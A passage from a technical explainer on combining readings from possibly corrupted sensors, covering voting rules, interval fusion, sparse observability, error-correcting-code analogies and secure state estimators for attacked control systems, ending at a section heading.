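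A small change in one reading can also make the result jump. If D reports an interval that starts just above 13, the result is [11.5, 12]. If D's interval starts at exactly 13, then B, C and D all cover the point 13, and the result widens to [11.5, 13]. Either A or D must then be faulty, but the readings do not show which, so the result has to allow for both possibilities. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the controller and jolt the machinery. He prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, whose interval runs from the (f+1)th highest lower end to the (f+1)th lowest upper end. This method gives [11.5, 13] before and after the change. Its interval always contains Marzullo's, so it is just as safe but sometimes wider.

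### Readers that need only be close

Several readers whose readings differ slightly may not need identical results. In approximate agreement, a problem that Dolev, Lynch and others introduced in the 1980s, honest parties must end up with values within a chosen distance of each other. Those values must also stay within the range of the honest inputs, as *Round and Resilience-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees and Block Graphs* (2025) states. The parties meet these conditions by exchanging values and moving them closer together in each round.

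A system needs more parties if each reading consists of several numbers, such as a position in space. The result must then usually lie in the smallest convex region that contains all the honest readings. With d numbers per reading, this takes more than (d+1)f parties if message delays have a known limit, and more than (d+2)f if they do not. For positions in three dimensions and f = 1, that means five and six parties respectively. Milentijević and Schmid (2026), in *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity*, reduced the first requirement to 3f+1 for any d by accepting a weaker guarantee. The results lie within about 2.45 radii of the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the honest readings.

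These guarantees relate the result to the honest readings, which may themselves be inaccurate. In *Proximal Byzantine Agreement*, presented at the distributed computing conference DISC in 2025, Shadmon and Arden prioritize accuracy over close agreement. They assume that honest errors follow some probability distribution, which the readers need not know. Each reader computes the geometric median of groups of at least 2f+1 readings, where a group's geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to its readings. It then keeps the group whose geometric median is most likely to be the true value. The readers do not exchange messages. The method needs 4f+1 sources, because each reader must choose among at least 3f+1 readings and another f may never arrive.

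In simulations with one corrupted source and symmetric random errors, the new method with five sources was about as accurate as an older method with 13. With asymmetric errors and few sources, it was more accurate than every alternative tested. The new method also returns a region that is certain to contain the geometric median of the honest readings, provided that at most f readings are corrupted. A controller can be set not to act when this region is too large.

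### Requiring every measurement to pass

Some measurements give only a pass or fail, such as whether a repaired boiler is safe to use. The strictest way to combine them is unanimity, where the overall result is a pass only if every measurement is a pass. A single correct fail then prevents a false pass, in which the system reports a bad outcome as good. But a single faulty measurement can block every true pass.

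Unanimity is one end of a scale of rules that require at least k passes out of n. If honest measurements never err, f corrupted ones cannot cause a false pass as long as f is less than k, and they cannot block a true success as long as f is at most n−k. Five measurements give these limits:

| Passes required | Corrupted measurements that cannot cause a false pass | Corrupted measurements that cannot block a true success |
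|---|---|---|
| 1 (any) | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (majority) | Up to 2 | Up to 2 |
| 4 | Up to 3 | Up to 1 |
| 5 (unanimity) | Up to 4 | 0 |

Protection against both errors requires 2f+1 measurements, the same number as correction.

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated five fallible validators that review the work of AI coding agents. An honest validator was right with probability 0.7, and the number of compromised validators ranged from zero to five, with 20,000 trials for each setting. When compromised validators approved everything, requiring unanimous approval let through less than 1% of bad work with up to two compromised validators, 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four, and 100% with all five. These figures are consistent with validators erring independently, since one honest validator passes bad work about 14.8% of the time and two both pass it about 0.148²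 = 2.2% of the time. More bad work would get through if honest validators tended to miss the same problems.

The other rules were weaker, but by less than the table above suggests. Majority voting let through 2.2% of bad work with two compromised validators, and a rule that required only one approval let through 0.8% with one. With simple vote counting, that one validator's approval would have been enough to pass everything. The rate stayed low because any validator could also veto the work, whatever the vote. The simulation therefore shows how well these rules work when combined with a veto, and is weaker evidence about voting alone.

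The veto is costly when the compromised validators block work instead of approving it. One validator that always used its veto stopped all good work under every rule. Strict rules are expensive even without an attacker. In a separate simulation of three honest validators that were right only half the time, the researchers measured both errors:

| Rule | Bad work approved | Good work refused |
|---|---|---|
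| Any | 10.5% | 52.5% |
| Majority | 6.1% | 64.9% |
| Unanimity | 1.6% | 87.6% |

Prifti and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that a wrongly blocked task is visible, because the system halts, names the validator responsible and refers the decision to a person, whereas a false pass goes unnoticed. But the votes alone do not show whether a lone objector is corrupted or is the only honest validator left, so whoever investigates needs other evidence. An operator who removes validators just for objecting too often may remove the last honest one.

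### Choosing a rule by the cost of each error

Counting votes and ranking readings are closely related. Suppose three pressure gauges monitor a tank with a limit of 100. Declaring the tank safe only if all three gauges read below 100 is the same as comparing the highest reading with the limit. Declaring it safe if at least two gauges read below 100 is the same as comparing the median with the limit. Using the highest reading instead of the median reduces the risk of missing a dangerous pressure, but lets one faulty gauge raise a false alarm on its own.

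The median is a sensible default when a controller needs a number at every moment and errors in either direction are about equally harmful. If one direction is worse and the sensors have reliable error limits, intervals let the designer be cautious without allowing any single sensor to determine the action. Marzullo gives two examples from a chemical plant. A relief valve should open if any pressure in the combined interval is above the maximum, because opening it unnecessarily is better than an explosion. A catalyst that is dangerous at low pressure should be added only if every pressure in the interval is above the minimum.

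Requiring unanimity makes sense when a false pass would do far more harm than a delay, and when someone has the time and evidence to investigate each refusal. It is a poor choice when stopping is dangerous. An aircraft in flight cannot wait for an engineer to find out which sensor is wrong, so its controls need a rule that keeps producing a usable value.

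## Recovering the state of a changing system

The rules for thermometers and gauges apply to sensors that all measure the same quantity. Many systems have sensors that measure different quantities, such as a vehicle's position and velocity, which change over time and are linked by the laws of motion. A vehicle that was at 100 metres a second ago and is at 110 metres now has averaged 10 metres per second, so position readings can expose a false velocity sensor. The reverse does not hold, because velocity readings alone do not determine where the vehicle is. The number of corrupted sensors a system can withstand therefore depends on what each sensor can reveal about the state, as well as on the number of sensors.

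### The linear model

Fawzi and colleagues describe the system at time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

- x(t) is the state at time t, a list of d numbers.
- A is a matrix (a table of numbers) that stands for the laws of motion. Multiplying the state by A gives the state one step later.
- y(t) is the list of n readings that the reader receives, one from each sensor.
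- C is a matrix with one row for each sensor. The row gives the weight of each part of the state in that sensor's true reading.
- e(t) is the list of errors that the attacker adds, with a zero for every honest sensor.

The reader knows A and C and receives y(t), but does not know the state or the errors. The equations omit commands to an engine or a valve because the reader knows them and can subtract their effect. The task is to find the initial state x(0), since repeatedly multiplying it by A gives every later state.

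At most f sensors have nonzero errors, and they are the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than computing an estimate. They add that attackers would be unlikely to give up sensors they already control. If an attacker does move from sensor to sensor, f must be at least the number of different sensors attacked during the period that the reader uses.

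The model is linear, meaning each reading is a weighted sum of the parts of the state. So if two initial states differ by z, their true readings at time t differ by CAᵗz. A sensor registers z if its entry in CAᵗz is nonzero for at least one time step. Otherwise, its true readings are the same for both states.

### When the reader can correct f attacks

Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can recover the state despite any attack on f sensors if and only if any two different initial states produce different readings on more than 2f sensors.

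To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some z registers on at most 2f sensors. Split those sensors into two groups of at most f each. In the first case, the state is x, and the attacker controls group 1 and makes it send the readings that state x+z would produce. In the second case, the state is x+z, and the attacker controls group 2 and makes it send the readings that state x would produce.

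| Sensors | State x, group 1 attacked | State x+z, group 2 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | False readings that fit x+z | True readings, which fit x+z |
| Group 2 | True readings, which fit x | False readings that fit x |
| All others | True readings, which fit both | True readings, which fit both |

Every sensor delivers the same readings whether the state is x or x+z, with a different group of at most f sensors attacked in each case. No procedure can therefore tell the two states apart.

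The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different states, x and x+z, could both explain the readings, each with at most f attacked sensors. Then at most 2f sensors are attacked under at least one of the explanations. Every other sensor is unattacked under both, so its true readings are the same for both states and it does not register z. The difference z therefore registers on at most 2f sensors. If every difference registers on more than 2f sensors, only one state fits the readings with f or fewer attacked sensors. Searching for the state that requires the fewest attacked sensors will find it, although the search can be very slow.

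An equivalent condition is easier to use when judging a design. A system is observable if the reader can work out its state from honest readings over time. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, call a system k-sparse observable if it stays observable after any k sensors are removed. If a difference z registers on at most 2f sensors, no sensor can tell x from x+z once those are removed, but if every difference registers on more than 2f, at least one sensor can still detect it after any 2f are removed. The reader can therefore correct f attacks exactly when the system is 2f-sparse observable. With f = 0, this is ordinary observability.

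At least one sensor must remain after 2f are removed, so f must be less than n/2. The largest possible f is n/2−1 rounded up, which is one attacked sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six. The 2f+1 rule for thermometers is the special case in which the state is a single fixed number and every sensor measures it. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports recovery with half or more of the sensors corrupted, but only under extra conditions.

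Collecting readings for longer helps only up to d time steps, where d is the number of variables in the state. If a sensor has not registered a difference by then, it never will, because the Cayley–Hamilton theorem makes every higher power of A a weighted sum of A⁰ through Aᵈ⁻¹.

### When the reader can detect f attacks

To go undetected, an attacker has to make a system in state x look like an unattacked system in another state, x+z. This means adding CAᵗz to the readings at each time t, which requires corrupting every sensor whose readings z would change. An attacker who controls f sensors can do this only if some nonzero z changes the readings of f sensors or fewer.

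The reader can therefore detect any attack on up to f sensors exactly when every nonzero difference registers on more than f sensors. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove in *On Redundant Observability* that this condition is equivalent to f-sparse observability. Detection fails only if the false readings could also occur without an attack. Correction takes twice the redundancy because it also fails if the readings could come from a different state under a different attack, which can account for another f sensors.

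The limits on correction and detection both depend on s, the smallest number of sensors whose readings can differ between two distinct states. An estimator can correct attacks on fewer than s/2 sensors and detect attacks on fewer than s. Lee and colleagues relate s to the security index, the minimum number of sensors an attacker must corrupt to remain undetectable.

### A vehicle with five sensors

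Suppose a vehicle moves along a straight road at constant velocity. Its state consists of its position in metres and its velocity in metres per second, and each time step is one second. The matrix A is [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Its first row sets the new position to the old position plus the velocity, and its second row leaves the velocity unchanged. Sensors P1, P2 and P3 measure position, and sensors V1 and V2 measure velocity.

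Take two states that differ by p in position and v in velocity. After t seconds, their true position readings differ by p + tv, and their true velocity readings differ by v. There are two cases:

- If v is not zero, both velocity sensors register the difference at once. The position sensors register it within two readings, because p and p + v cannot both be zero. All five sensors register it.
- If v is zero, the states differ only by a constant position offset p. The three position sensors register it, and the velocity sensors never do.

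So s is 3. The reader can correct one attack, because 3 is more than 2 × 1 but not more than 2 × 2, and can detect two. Removing sensors gives the same answer. If any two are removed, at least one position sensor remains, and its successive readings also give the velocity, but without P1, P2 and P3 the reader can't determine where the vehicle is.

In the table below, the vehicle starts at 100 metres and moves at 10 metres per second. The attacker adds 10 metres to some of the position readings, and both velocity sensors correctly read 10.

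| Attacked sensors | P1, P2, P3 at the start | One second later | Starting positions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 110, 100, 100 | 120, 110, 110 | 100 with one false sensor, or 110 with two |
| P1 and P2 | 110, 110, 100 | 120, 120, 110 | 110 with one false sensor, or 100 with two |
| P1, P2 and P3 | 110, 110, 110 | 120, 120, 120 | 110 with no false sensors, or 100 with three |

If at most one sensor is attacked, only a start at 100 metres fits the first row. If two may be attacked, either position is possible in the first two rows, and the reader knows only that some sensor is giving false readings. The third row shows no sign of an attack.

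Tan, Ong and colleagues relate the number of possible states to sensor redundancy in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025). When up to f sensors may be false, the measurements leave one possible state if the system is 2f-sparse observable and a finite number if it is only f-sparse observable. With less redundancy, there may be infinitely many. The vehicle falls into each of these cases in turn as f rises from one to three. At three, the attacker may control every position sensor, so the vehicle could be anywhere on the road.

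Replacing the two velocity sensors with position sensors raises the limits. Any difference between two states then shows up in the readings of all five sensors, so the estimator can correct attacks on up to two sensors and detect attacks on up to four.

| Five sensors | Fewest that register some difference (s) | Attacks the reader can correct | Attacks the reader can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 position | 5 | 2 | 4 |
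| 4 position, 1 velocity | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 position, 2 velocity | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 position, 4 velocity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 velocity | 0 | Position unknown even without an attack | Position unknown even without an attack |

Only one of the five designs can correct two attacks, although the number of sensors alone would suggest that all five can. The sensor count overstates the tolerance whenever some sensors provide no information about part of the state. The tolerance depends on how many sensors respond to the hardest-to-detect difference between two states.

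The limit can also vary between parts of the state. With three position and two velocity sensors, any two states with different velocities differ on all five sensors. The reader can therefore recover the velocity despite two attacks, though the position is then in doubt. In the second row of the table of attacks, the velocity is 10 for both possible starting positions. A designer who needs only the velocity could safely plan for f = 2 with these sensors.

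### Why most systems reach the maximum and real ones may not

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems reach the maximum, which is n/2−1 rounded up. "Almost all" means that a system with random real numbers in A and C would reach the maximum with probability one. The vehicle is an exception because C contains exact zeros where the velocity sensors do not measure position. If each velocity sensor instead measured the velocity plus a thousandth of the position, every sensor would register every difference, and the design with three position sensors could in theory correct two attacks.

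That would be of little practical use to an engineer, because an offset of 10 metres would change the velocity readings by 0.01 metres per second, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Exact zeros are also common in engineered systems, because designers choose many sensors to measure one thing and ignore the rest. Designers can infer little about a particular design from the theorem, so they still have to check the design itself.

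A power network that Fawzi and colleagues use as a test case shows how large the gap can be. It has five generators and 35 sensors, 34 that measure power at various points and one that measures the rotor angle of a generator. Power flows depend on the differences between angles, so if all the angles shift by the same amount, only the rotor-angle sensor detects it. In theory, a system with 35 sensors can correct attacks on at most 17 of them. This network cannot guarantee correcting an attack on even one, because the state becomes unobservable if the attacker takes the rotor-angle sensor. Fawzi and colleagues therefore excluded that sensor from their simulated attacks.

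A designer can raise a system's tolerance to corrupted sensors by adding sensors of the right kind or by changing how the system moves. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant whose local controller has wired sensors that the attacker cannot reach, while a remote monitoring centre relies on vulnerable wireless links. They proved that if the controller can steer every part of the state, a feedback rule can raise the monitoring centre's tolerance to the maximum. The designer can still choose almost freely how quickly the plant settles.

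Suppose a local controller adjusts the vehicle's velocity in proportion to its distance from a fixed target. Two vehicles that start at different positions with the same velocity will have different velocities one second later. The velocity sensors now register a position offset, so all five sensors register every difference and the monitoring centre can correct two attacks.

### The link to error-correcting codes

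The error-correcting codes that inspired Fawzi and colleagues turn a message into a codeword by adding redundant symbols. The distance between two codewords is the number of symbols in which they differ. If every pair of codewords is at least a distance D apart, the recipient can correct any number of wrong symbols below D/2 and detect any number below D.

Mishra and colleagues apply this to sensors by treating each sensor's readings over d time steps as one symbol, so the n sensors together produce a codeword of n symbols for each initial state. An attack on f sensors changes at most f symbols. If k is the largest number such that removing any k sensors leaves the system observable, the code's minimum distance is k+1, which equals s. The limits for correction and detection then follow from the standard rules for codes.

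Their example has five sensors, a minimum distance of four and two attacked sensors. Two states give the same reading on sensor 1 and different readings on the other four. Sensors 2 and 3 report values that match one state, and sensors 4 and 5 report values that match the other. Either state is consistent with the readings if exactly two sensors were attacked, so an estimator cannot tell which state is correct. The same problem would arise in a vehicle with one velocity sensor and four position sensors if two position sensors read 100 metres and the other two read 110.

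Coding theory also shows that the limits on correcting and detecting errors can't be assumed to hold at the same time. A vehicle with three position sensors can correct one attack or detect two, but no single procedure does both. If a procedure accepts any state that requires only one sensor to be wrong, it will accept a false position when an attacker shifts P1 and P2 together. A majority vote among three thermometers fails in the same way when two give the same false reading.

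In general, suppose the reader accepts a state if at most c sensors disagree with it, and otherwise raises an alarm. If b sensors are attacked, a false state can pass only if its difference from the true state registers on no more than b + c sensors, since every other sensor is honest and agrees with both states. The reader is therefore safe from accepting a false state as long as b + c is less than s. Five position sensors allow three settings:

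| Attacks corrected (c) | Largest number of attacks that cannot make the reader accept a false state (b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |

A designer who chooses to correct two attacks gives up any assurance of an alarm if there are three.

One important limit of the analogy is that an engineer can choose a code's matrix but not a physical system's laws of motion, as Fawzi and colleagues point out. The designer of a measurement system can influence the "code" only by choosing sensors or feedback.

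### Noise

All these results assume honest sensors are exact. With measurement noise, an estimator can no longer be expected to recover the state exactly or detect every attack, because an attacker can introduce errors small enough to look like noise. But if the noise is bounded, the harm an undetected attack can do is bounded too.

Lee and colleagues work this out for noise with a known upper limit. Their method uses least squares to find the state that best fits all the readings, then compares each sensor's reading with that fit. If any reading is off by more than √n times the noise limit, some sensor must be under attack. Otherwise, if the system is f-sparse observable, the estimate differs from the true state by at most a fixed multiple of the noise limit, whatever errors the attacker chose.

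For example, take three thermometers accurate to half a degree, with at most one attacked. The reader averages them and raises an alarm if any reading is more than 0.87 degrees from the average. If there is no alarm, the formula of Lee and colleagues puts the average within about 1.4 degrees of the true temperature. In other systems the multiple can be much larger, depending on how weakly the least informative set of n−f sensors responds to some change in the state. This is why a velocity sensor that barely responds to position helps so little.

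Correction has a similar guarantee. In *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha built an estimator for systems that can correct f attacks, and proved that its error eventually stays within fixed multiples of the largest noise and the largest outside disturbance. The bound does not depend on the size of the attack, so it holds even if an attacker adds a million metres to a position reading.

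Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a single extreme reading doesn't prove that a sensor is corrupted. Mishra and colleagues instead test groups of n−f sensors over a long period. They accept a group if its readings deviate from the group's own estimate by no more than noise would explain. Detection still requires f-sparse observability and correction 2f-sparse observability, but both succeed with high probability rather than certainty. The detector checks only for attacks that make the estimate worse than noise alone would.

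Mishra and colleagues also found the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee. An attacker can always make f of the n sensors useless by having them report zero, so no estimator can guarantee a smaller error than the best achievable with the least informative set of n−f sensors. Given a long enough period, their method comes as close to that limit as desired. Their proof assumes that the attacker cannot predict future noise.

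### Attacked actuators

An attacker may also take over actuators, such as a vehicle's engine. The commands that the system actually received are then unknown, so their effect cannot be subtracted from the sensor readings. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact condition for recovering the state when up to r actuators and f sensors are under attack. After any 2f sensors are removed, the rest must still determine the state, even if the commands to any 2r actuators are unknown. As before, the factor of two arises because attacks on either of two different sets of r actuators and f sensors could explain the same readings.

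The number of attacked sensors must still be less than half the total, but there is no such limit for actuators. In some systems, such as the vehicle with three position and two velocity sensors, the reader can recover the state even if every actuator is under attack. Suppose the vehicle's only actuator is an engine that changes the velocity at each step. The position one second from now equals the present position plus the present velocity, whatever the engine does. The reader can therefore work out the present velocity one second later from a single position sensor, without knowing the engine commands. The reader can still correct one attacked sensor while the attacker controls the engine.

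An operator who knows a system's state may still be unable to control it. An attacker who controls a vehicle's only engine can drive it anywhere it is able to go, and Fawzi and colleagues note that in general no control rule can keep a system stable when its actuators are under attack.

If only sensors are under attack, estimation and control are almost the same problem. A controller that can recover the state can use it to stabilise the system, and Fawzi and colleagues proved that the converse essentially holds. If some control rule brings the system to rest quickly enough despite every attack on f sensors, the readings contain enough information to recover the state despite those attacks. A designer therefore cannot get around the limit by having the controller act directly on the readings without estimating the state.

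### Continuous time and nonlinear systems

Physical systems move continuously, and Chong and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for continuous time. They say they did not know of the earlier discrete-time results when they wrote their paper. An estimator can recover the state despite attacks on f of the n sensors if and only if n is greater than 2f and the system is observable from every set of n−2f sensors. They found it "somewhat unexpected" that more than 2f sensors were necessary, since f+1 sensors already include at least one that is uncorrupted.

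In this model, an arbitrarily short record is enough to recover the state. In practice, noise rules this out. Calculating a velocity from two positions measured a thousandth of a second apart, for example, multiplies any error in those positions by a thousand.

Nonlinear systems are harder because the gap between two sets of true readings no longer depends only on the difference between the two states, so the designer has to consider every pair of states. Whether a nonlinear system is observable can also depend on how it is operated. For example, a camera that shows only the direction of a fixed object cannot reveal the object's distance while the camera stands still, but it can once it moves sideways.

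Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation*, avoid this difficulty by requiring that any information about the state that can be recovered from a sensor under one input can be recovered under every input. For such systems with limited noise, they built a detector that works if the system remains observable after any f sensors are removed, and an estimator that works if it remains observable after any 2f are removed. Without noise, the coding argument of Mishra and colleagues applies to all nonlinear systems, because it depends only on the number of sensors whose readings differ between two states.

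## Checking a design and computing the estimate

A designer needs to plan for two calculations. The first is done once and finds how many attacks a proposed system could tolerate. The second runs for as long as the system does and estimates its state from readings that may be false. Both can take impractically long when there are many sensors, but they are quick for an important class of systems.

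### Testing a design

A reader can correct f attacks only if the system stays observable after losing any 2f sensors, which the designer can test directly. For each set of 2f sensors, the designer deletes their rows from C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of variables in the state, and stacks the rows that remain. The remaining sensors determine the state if this matrix has rank d, which means that any two different states produce different values in at least one row.

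For the vehicle with three position and two velocity sensors, d is 2. Deleting all three position sensors leaves only copies of the row [0, 1], which have rank 1. One remaining position sensor is enough to pass, because its rows [1, 0] and [1, 1] have rank 2.

The security index, s, is the size of the smallest set of sensors whose removal breaks observability, and it sets the limits on both detection and correction. A designer can also calculate an index for each sensor, which is the size of the smallest undetectable attack that includes it. In the vehicle, this index is three for a position sensor but five for a velocity sensor, because a false velocity also contradicts the position readings. In the power network with 35 sensors, the rotor-angle sensor has an index of one, so it is the weakest point.

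A designer with a target f needs to test only the removal of each set of exactly 2f sensors, since removing fewer can do no more harm. There are 10 such sets for the vehicle with f = 1, and 23.5 million for 35 sensors with f = 4. Without a target, finding s can take up to 2ⁿ rank checks, as Fawzi and colleagues point out. For 35 sensors, that is about 34 billion. Rejecting a bad design may be much quicker, because the designer can stop at the first set whose removal breaks observability.

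No method can avoid this growth for every system unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of apparently hard problems all have fast solutions. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, using systems whose state never changes, so repeated readings add no information. For these systems, the test is whether a table of numbers with n rows and d columns contains d rows that fail to determine the state. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in the family.

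### A class of systems with a quick test

The test becomes easy if, as Mao and colleagues require, every eigenvalue of A has geometric multiplicity one. An eigenvector of A is a difference between two states that A only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue, and the condition means that all the eigenvectors for a given eigenvalue lie along a single line. The designer then counts the sensors that respond to a difference along each line, and the smallest count is s.

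The vehicle has only one such direction, a constant offset in position. Three sensors respond to it, so s is 3, and there is no need to go through sets of sensors.

If an eigenvalue has two independent eigenvectors, every mixture of them is also an eigenvector, so there are too many to check one by one. Suppose two unconnected tanks have constant levels and three gauges each. Removing any two gauges leaves at least one on each tank, so the reader can correct one attack. The general form of the quick test counts the sensors that can each register every eigenvector with a given eigenvalue. No gauge measures both tanks, so the count is zero and the test fails, even though the reader can correct one attack. A pass is reliable for any system, but a fail is conclusive only if the eigenvalue condition holds.

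A random matrix meets the condition with probability one, but engineered systems often contain identical parts, which can violate it. For example, a vehicle that obeys the same laws of motion north–south and east–west does not meet the condition. If each sensor measures only one of those directions, the designer can instead test the two directions separately.

Li and Mo (2021), in *Efficient Secure State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attack*, extended the quick test to systems with Gaussian noise. They require the condition only for eigenvalues of magnitude one or more, and count sensors only for the corresponding parts of the state. The other parts decay on their own, so a secure estimate does not need redundant sensors for them.

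### Searching for the fewest corrupted sensors

The most direct estimator searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the readings. It first tests the case where no sensor is corrupted, then each single sensor, then each pair, and so on. For each set, it checks whether some state exactly fits the readings from all the other sensors, and it stops at the first set that works. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this exhaustive estimator recovers the state despite f corrupted sensors whenever any estimator can.

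There are 21,700 sets to try with 20 sensors and f = 5, and nearly eight quadrillion with 60 sensors and f = 20. The search must be repeated for every new estimate. Mao and colleagues proved that this problem is also NP-hard in general.

In systems that pass the quick test with s of at least 2f+1, the estimator can take a vote instead of searching. It splits the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue. Every sensor that responds to a part can calculate it from its own readings over time, and the estimator takes the majority value. Each position sensor in the vehicle can calculate both position and velocity from two successive readings, so the estimator only needs to take a vote among the three.

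In 2025, Tan and colleagues adapted the vote to systems with too little redundancy to identify a single state. One of their simulations has four state variables and 11 sensors, five of them corrupted, and at least nine sensors respond to each eigenvalue. The true value of each part gets at least four votes, but a false value may also get four. Each part therefore has at most two candidates, which leaves at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check, compared with 462 sets of sensors in a brute-force search. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of parts, so Tan and colleagues' fastest method doesn't check them. It takes the most dangerous candidate for each part and chooses a command that is safe even if all of those candidates are true. The simulated system stayed within its safety limits, though the controller departed further from the intended commands than it would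 have with an exact search.

For systems outside the quick class, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, shortened the search with a satisfiability solver, a program that finds true-or-false assignments consistent with a list of logical rules. It works in a loop:

1. The solver picks a set of at most f sensors to treat as corrupted.
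2. A least-squares calculation checks whether one state fits all the others.
3. If none does, the program finds a small group of sensors that contradict each other and adds the rule that at least one of them is corrupted.

Suppose the vehicle's position sensor P1 reads 110 metres, P2 and P3 read 100, and at most one sensor is corrupted (f = 1). P1 and P2 contradict each other, so one of them is corrupted. If the solver first tests P2 as the corrupted sensor, it finds that P1 and P3 also contradict each other. Only P1 belongs to both pairs, so P1 is the corrupted sensor. Each contradiction gives the solver a rule that at least one sensor in the group is corrupted. The rule excludes every candidate set that treats the whole group as honest, and smaller groups save the most time because they exclude more sets.

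In tests with up to 60 sensors, these rules cut the number of rounds about 50-fold compared with excluding one set at a time. But for 60 sensors and f = 20, the proven limit on the number of rounds is about eight quadrillion, no better than exhaustive search. Shoukry and colleagues also ran speed tests with up to 150 state variables or 150 sensors, and report running times about a tenth of those of alternative methods. A commercial optimisation program scaled better with the number of sensors but worse with the number of state variables. Half the sensors were under attack in these speed tests, more than any method can guarantee to correct, so the results show typical speed and not worst-case protection.

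### Convex relaxation

Fawzi and colleagues avoid the search by minimising the total size of the sensors' disagreements with a state, instead of the number of sensors that disagree. Standard software solves this convex problem efficiently. For thermometers in one room, the result is the median.

The relaxation requires a stricter condition than the exhaustive decoder does. The exhaustive decoder needs every difference between two states to change the readings of more than 2f sensors by any nonzero amount. The relaxation needs the total response of any f sensors to each such difference to be smaller than the total response of the rest.

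Suppose three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 1. Sensor A reports ten times the quantity, while B and C report the quantity itself. An attacker changes A's reading from 10 to 20.

| Estimate | Sensors that disagree | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | A, by 10 | 10 |
| 2 (false) | B and C, by 1 each | 2 |

The exhaustive decoder correctly returns 1, but the relaxation returns 2. Dividing A's readings by ten fixes this example. Li and Mo point out that checking the stricter condition is itself NP-hard, so a designer may not find such problems easily in larger systems.

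Fawzi and colleagues tested the relaxation on a random system with 25 state variables and 20 sensors, where the theoretical limit is nine attacked sensors. It recovered the state in all 200 trials for each number of attacked sensors up to five. In the power network, with the rotor-angle sensor excluded from attack, it always succeeded with up to four attacked sensors and more than 90% of the time with up to 12. They chose the attacked sensors at random, so a deliberate attacker could do more damage with the same number.

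### Banks of observers

The methods so far analyse a batch of recent readings. An observer instead keeps a running estimate, using the laws of motion to predict the next readings and correcting the estimate by how far the actual readings differ. A bank of observers has one observer for every set of n−f sensors and one for every set of n−2f. The estimator selects the larger set whose estimate agrees best with those of the smaller sets inside it. At least one larger set is entirely uncorrupted, so its estimate always agrees closely with those of its smaller sets. Every larger set also contains an uncorrupted smaller set, so a badly wrong estimate must disagree with that one.

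This takes 15 observers for five sensors with f = 1, and about 200,000 for 20 sensors with f = 5. Chong and colleagues combined the bank into a single large observer, but it still has an output for every set. Li and Mo's method needs only one local estimator per sensor and combines the local estimates by convex optimisation. With no attack, the result has an adjustable probability of matching that of a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for noisy linear systems.

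Observers can also handle readings that arrive at uneven intervals. Gootzen and Chong (2026), in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, built one for linear systems with a nonlinear feedback term and demonstrated it on a low-voltage power grid. All sensors must report at the same time, and the gaps between readings must have a known maximum. If fewer than half the sensors are under attack, the estimation error stays within a bound that does not depend on the attack.

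| Method | Does it reach the theoretical limit? | Work for each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Yes | Up to one fit for every set of at most f sensors |
| Vote on each part of the state | Yes, under the eigenvalue condition | Small, even with many sensors |
| Satisfiability solver | Yes | Usually far less than exhaustive search, but not in the worst case |
| Convex relaxation | Only if the stricter condition holds | One convex problem |
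| Bank of observers | Yes | One update for every set of n−f and n−2f sensors |

### When the attacked sensors change

All these methods assume that the same sensors stay corrupted. Chang, Hu and Tomlin (2015), in *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, question that assumption. They cite research on a traffic network in which an intruder who gained access at one point could send commands to any intersection. If an attacker alters a different single sensor at each step, a decoder that counts corrupted sensors will soon count every sensor as corrupted.

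Chang and colleagues count false readings instead. If at most f sensors give false readings at each of T steps, the total is at most fT. Their decoder looks for a state that explains the data with few false readings. They proved that the maximum number of correctable attacks is just under half the number of sensors, the same as when the set of attacked sensors is fixed.

A particular system may still tolerate less. Suppose a carousel with three seats turns one place at each step, past three fixed sensors that each weigh the seat in front of them. If the same sensor stays corrupted, the other two still weigh every seat, so whoever reads the sensors can correct the error. But an attacker who switches sensors as the carousel turns can follow one seat and report it as empty every time, and the person reading the sensors cannot even detect the attack.

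*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) uses machine learning to defend against attackers who may choose new sensors at every step. The defender need not know how many sensors are attacked. The method learns only from unattacked data and discards the readings it identifies as false. The paper calculates the worst attack directly instead of trying out many, but it presents results only for states that consist of a single number.

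### How a sound design fails in use

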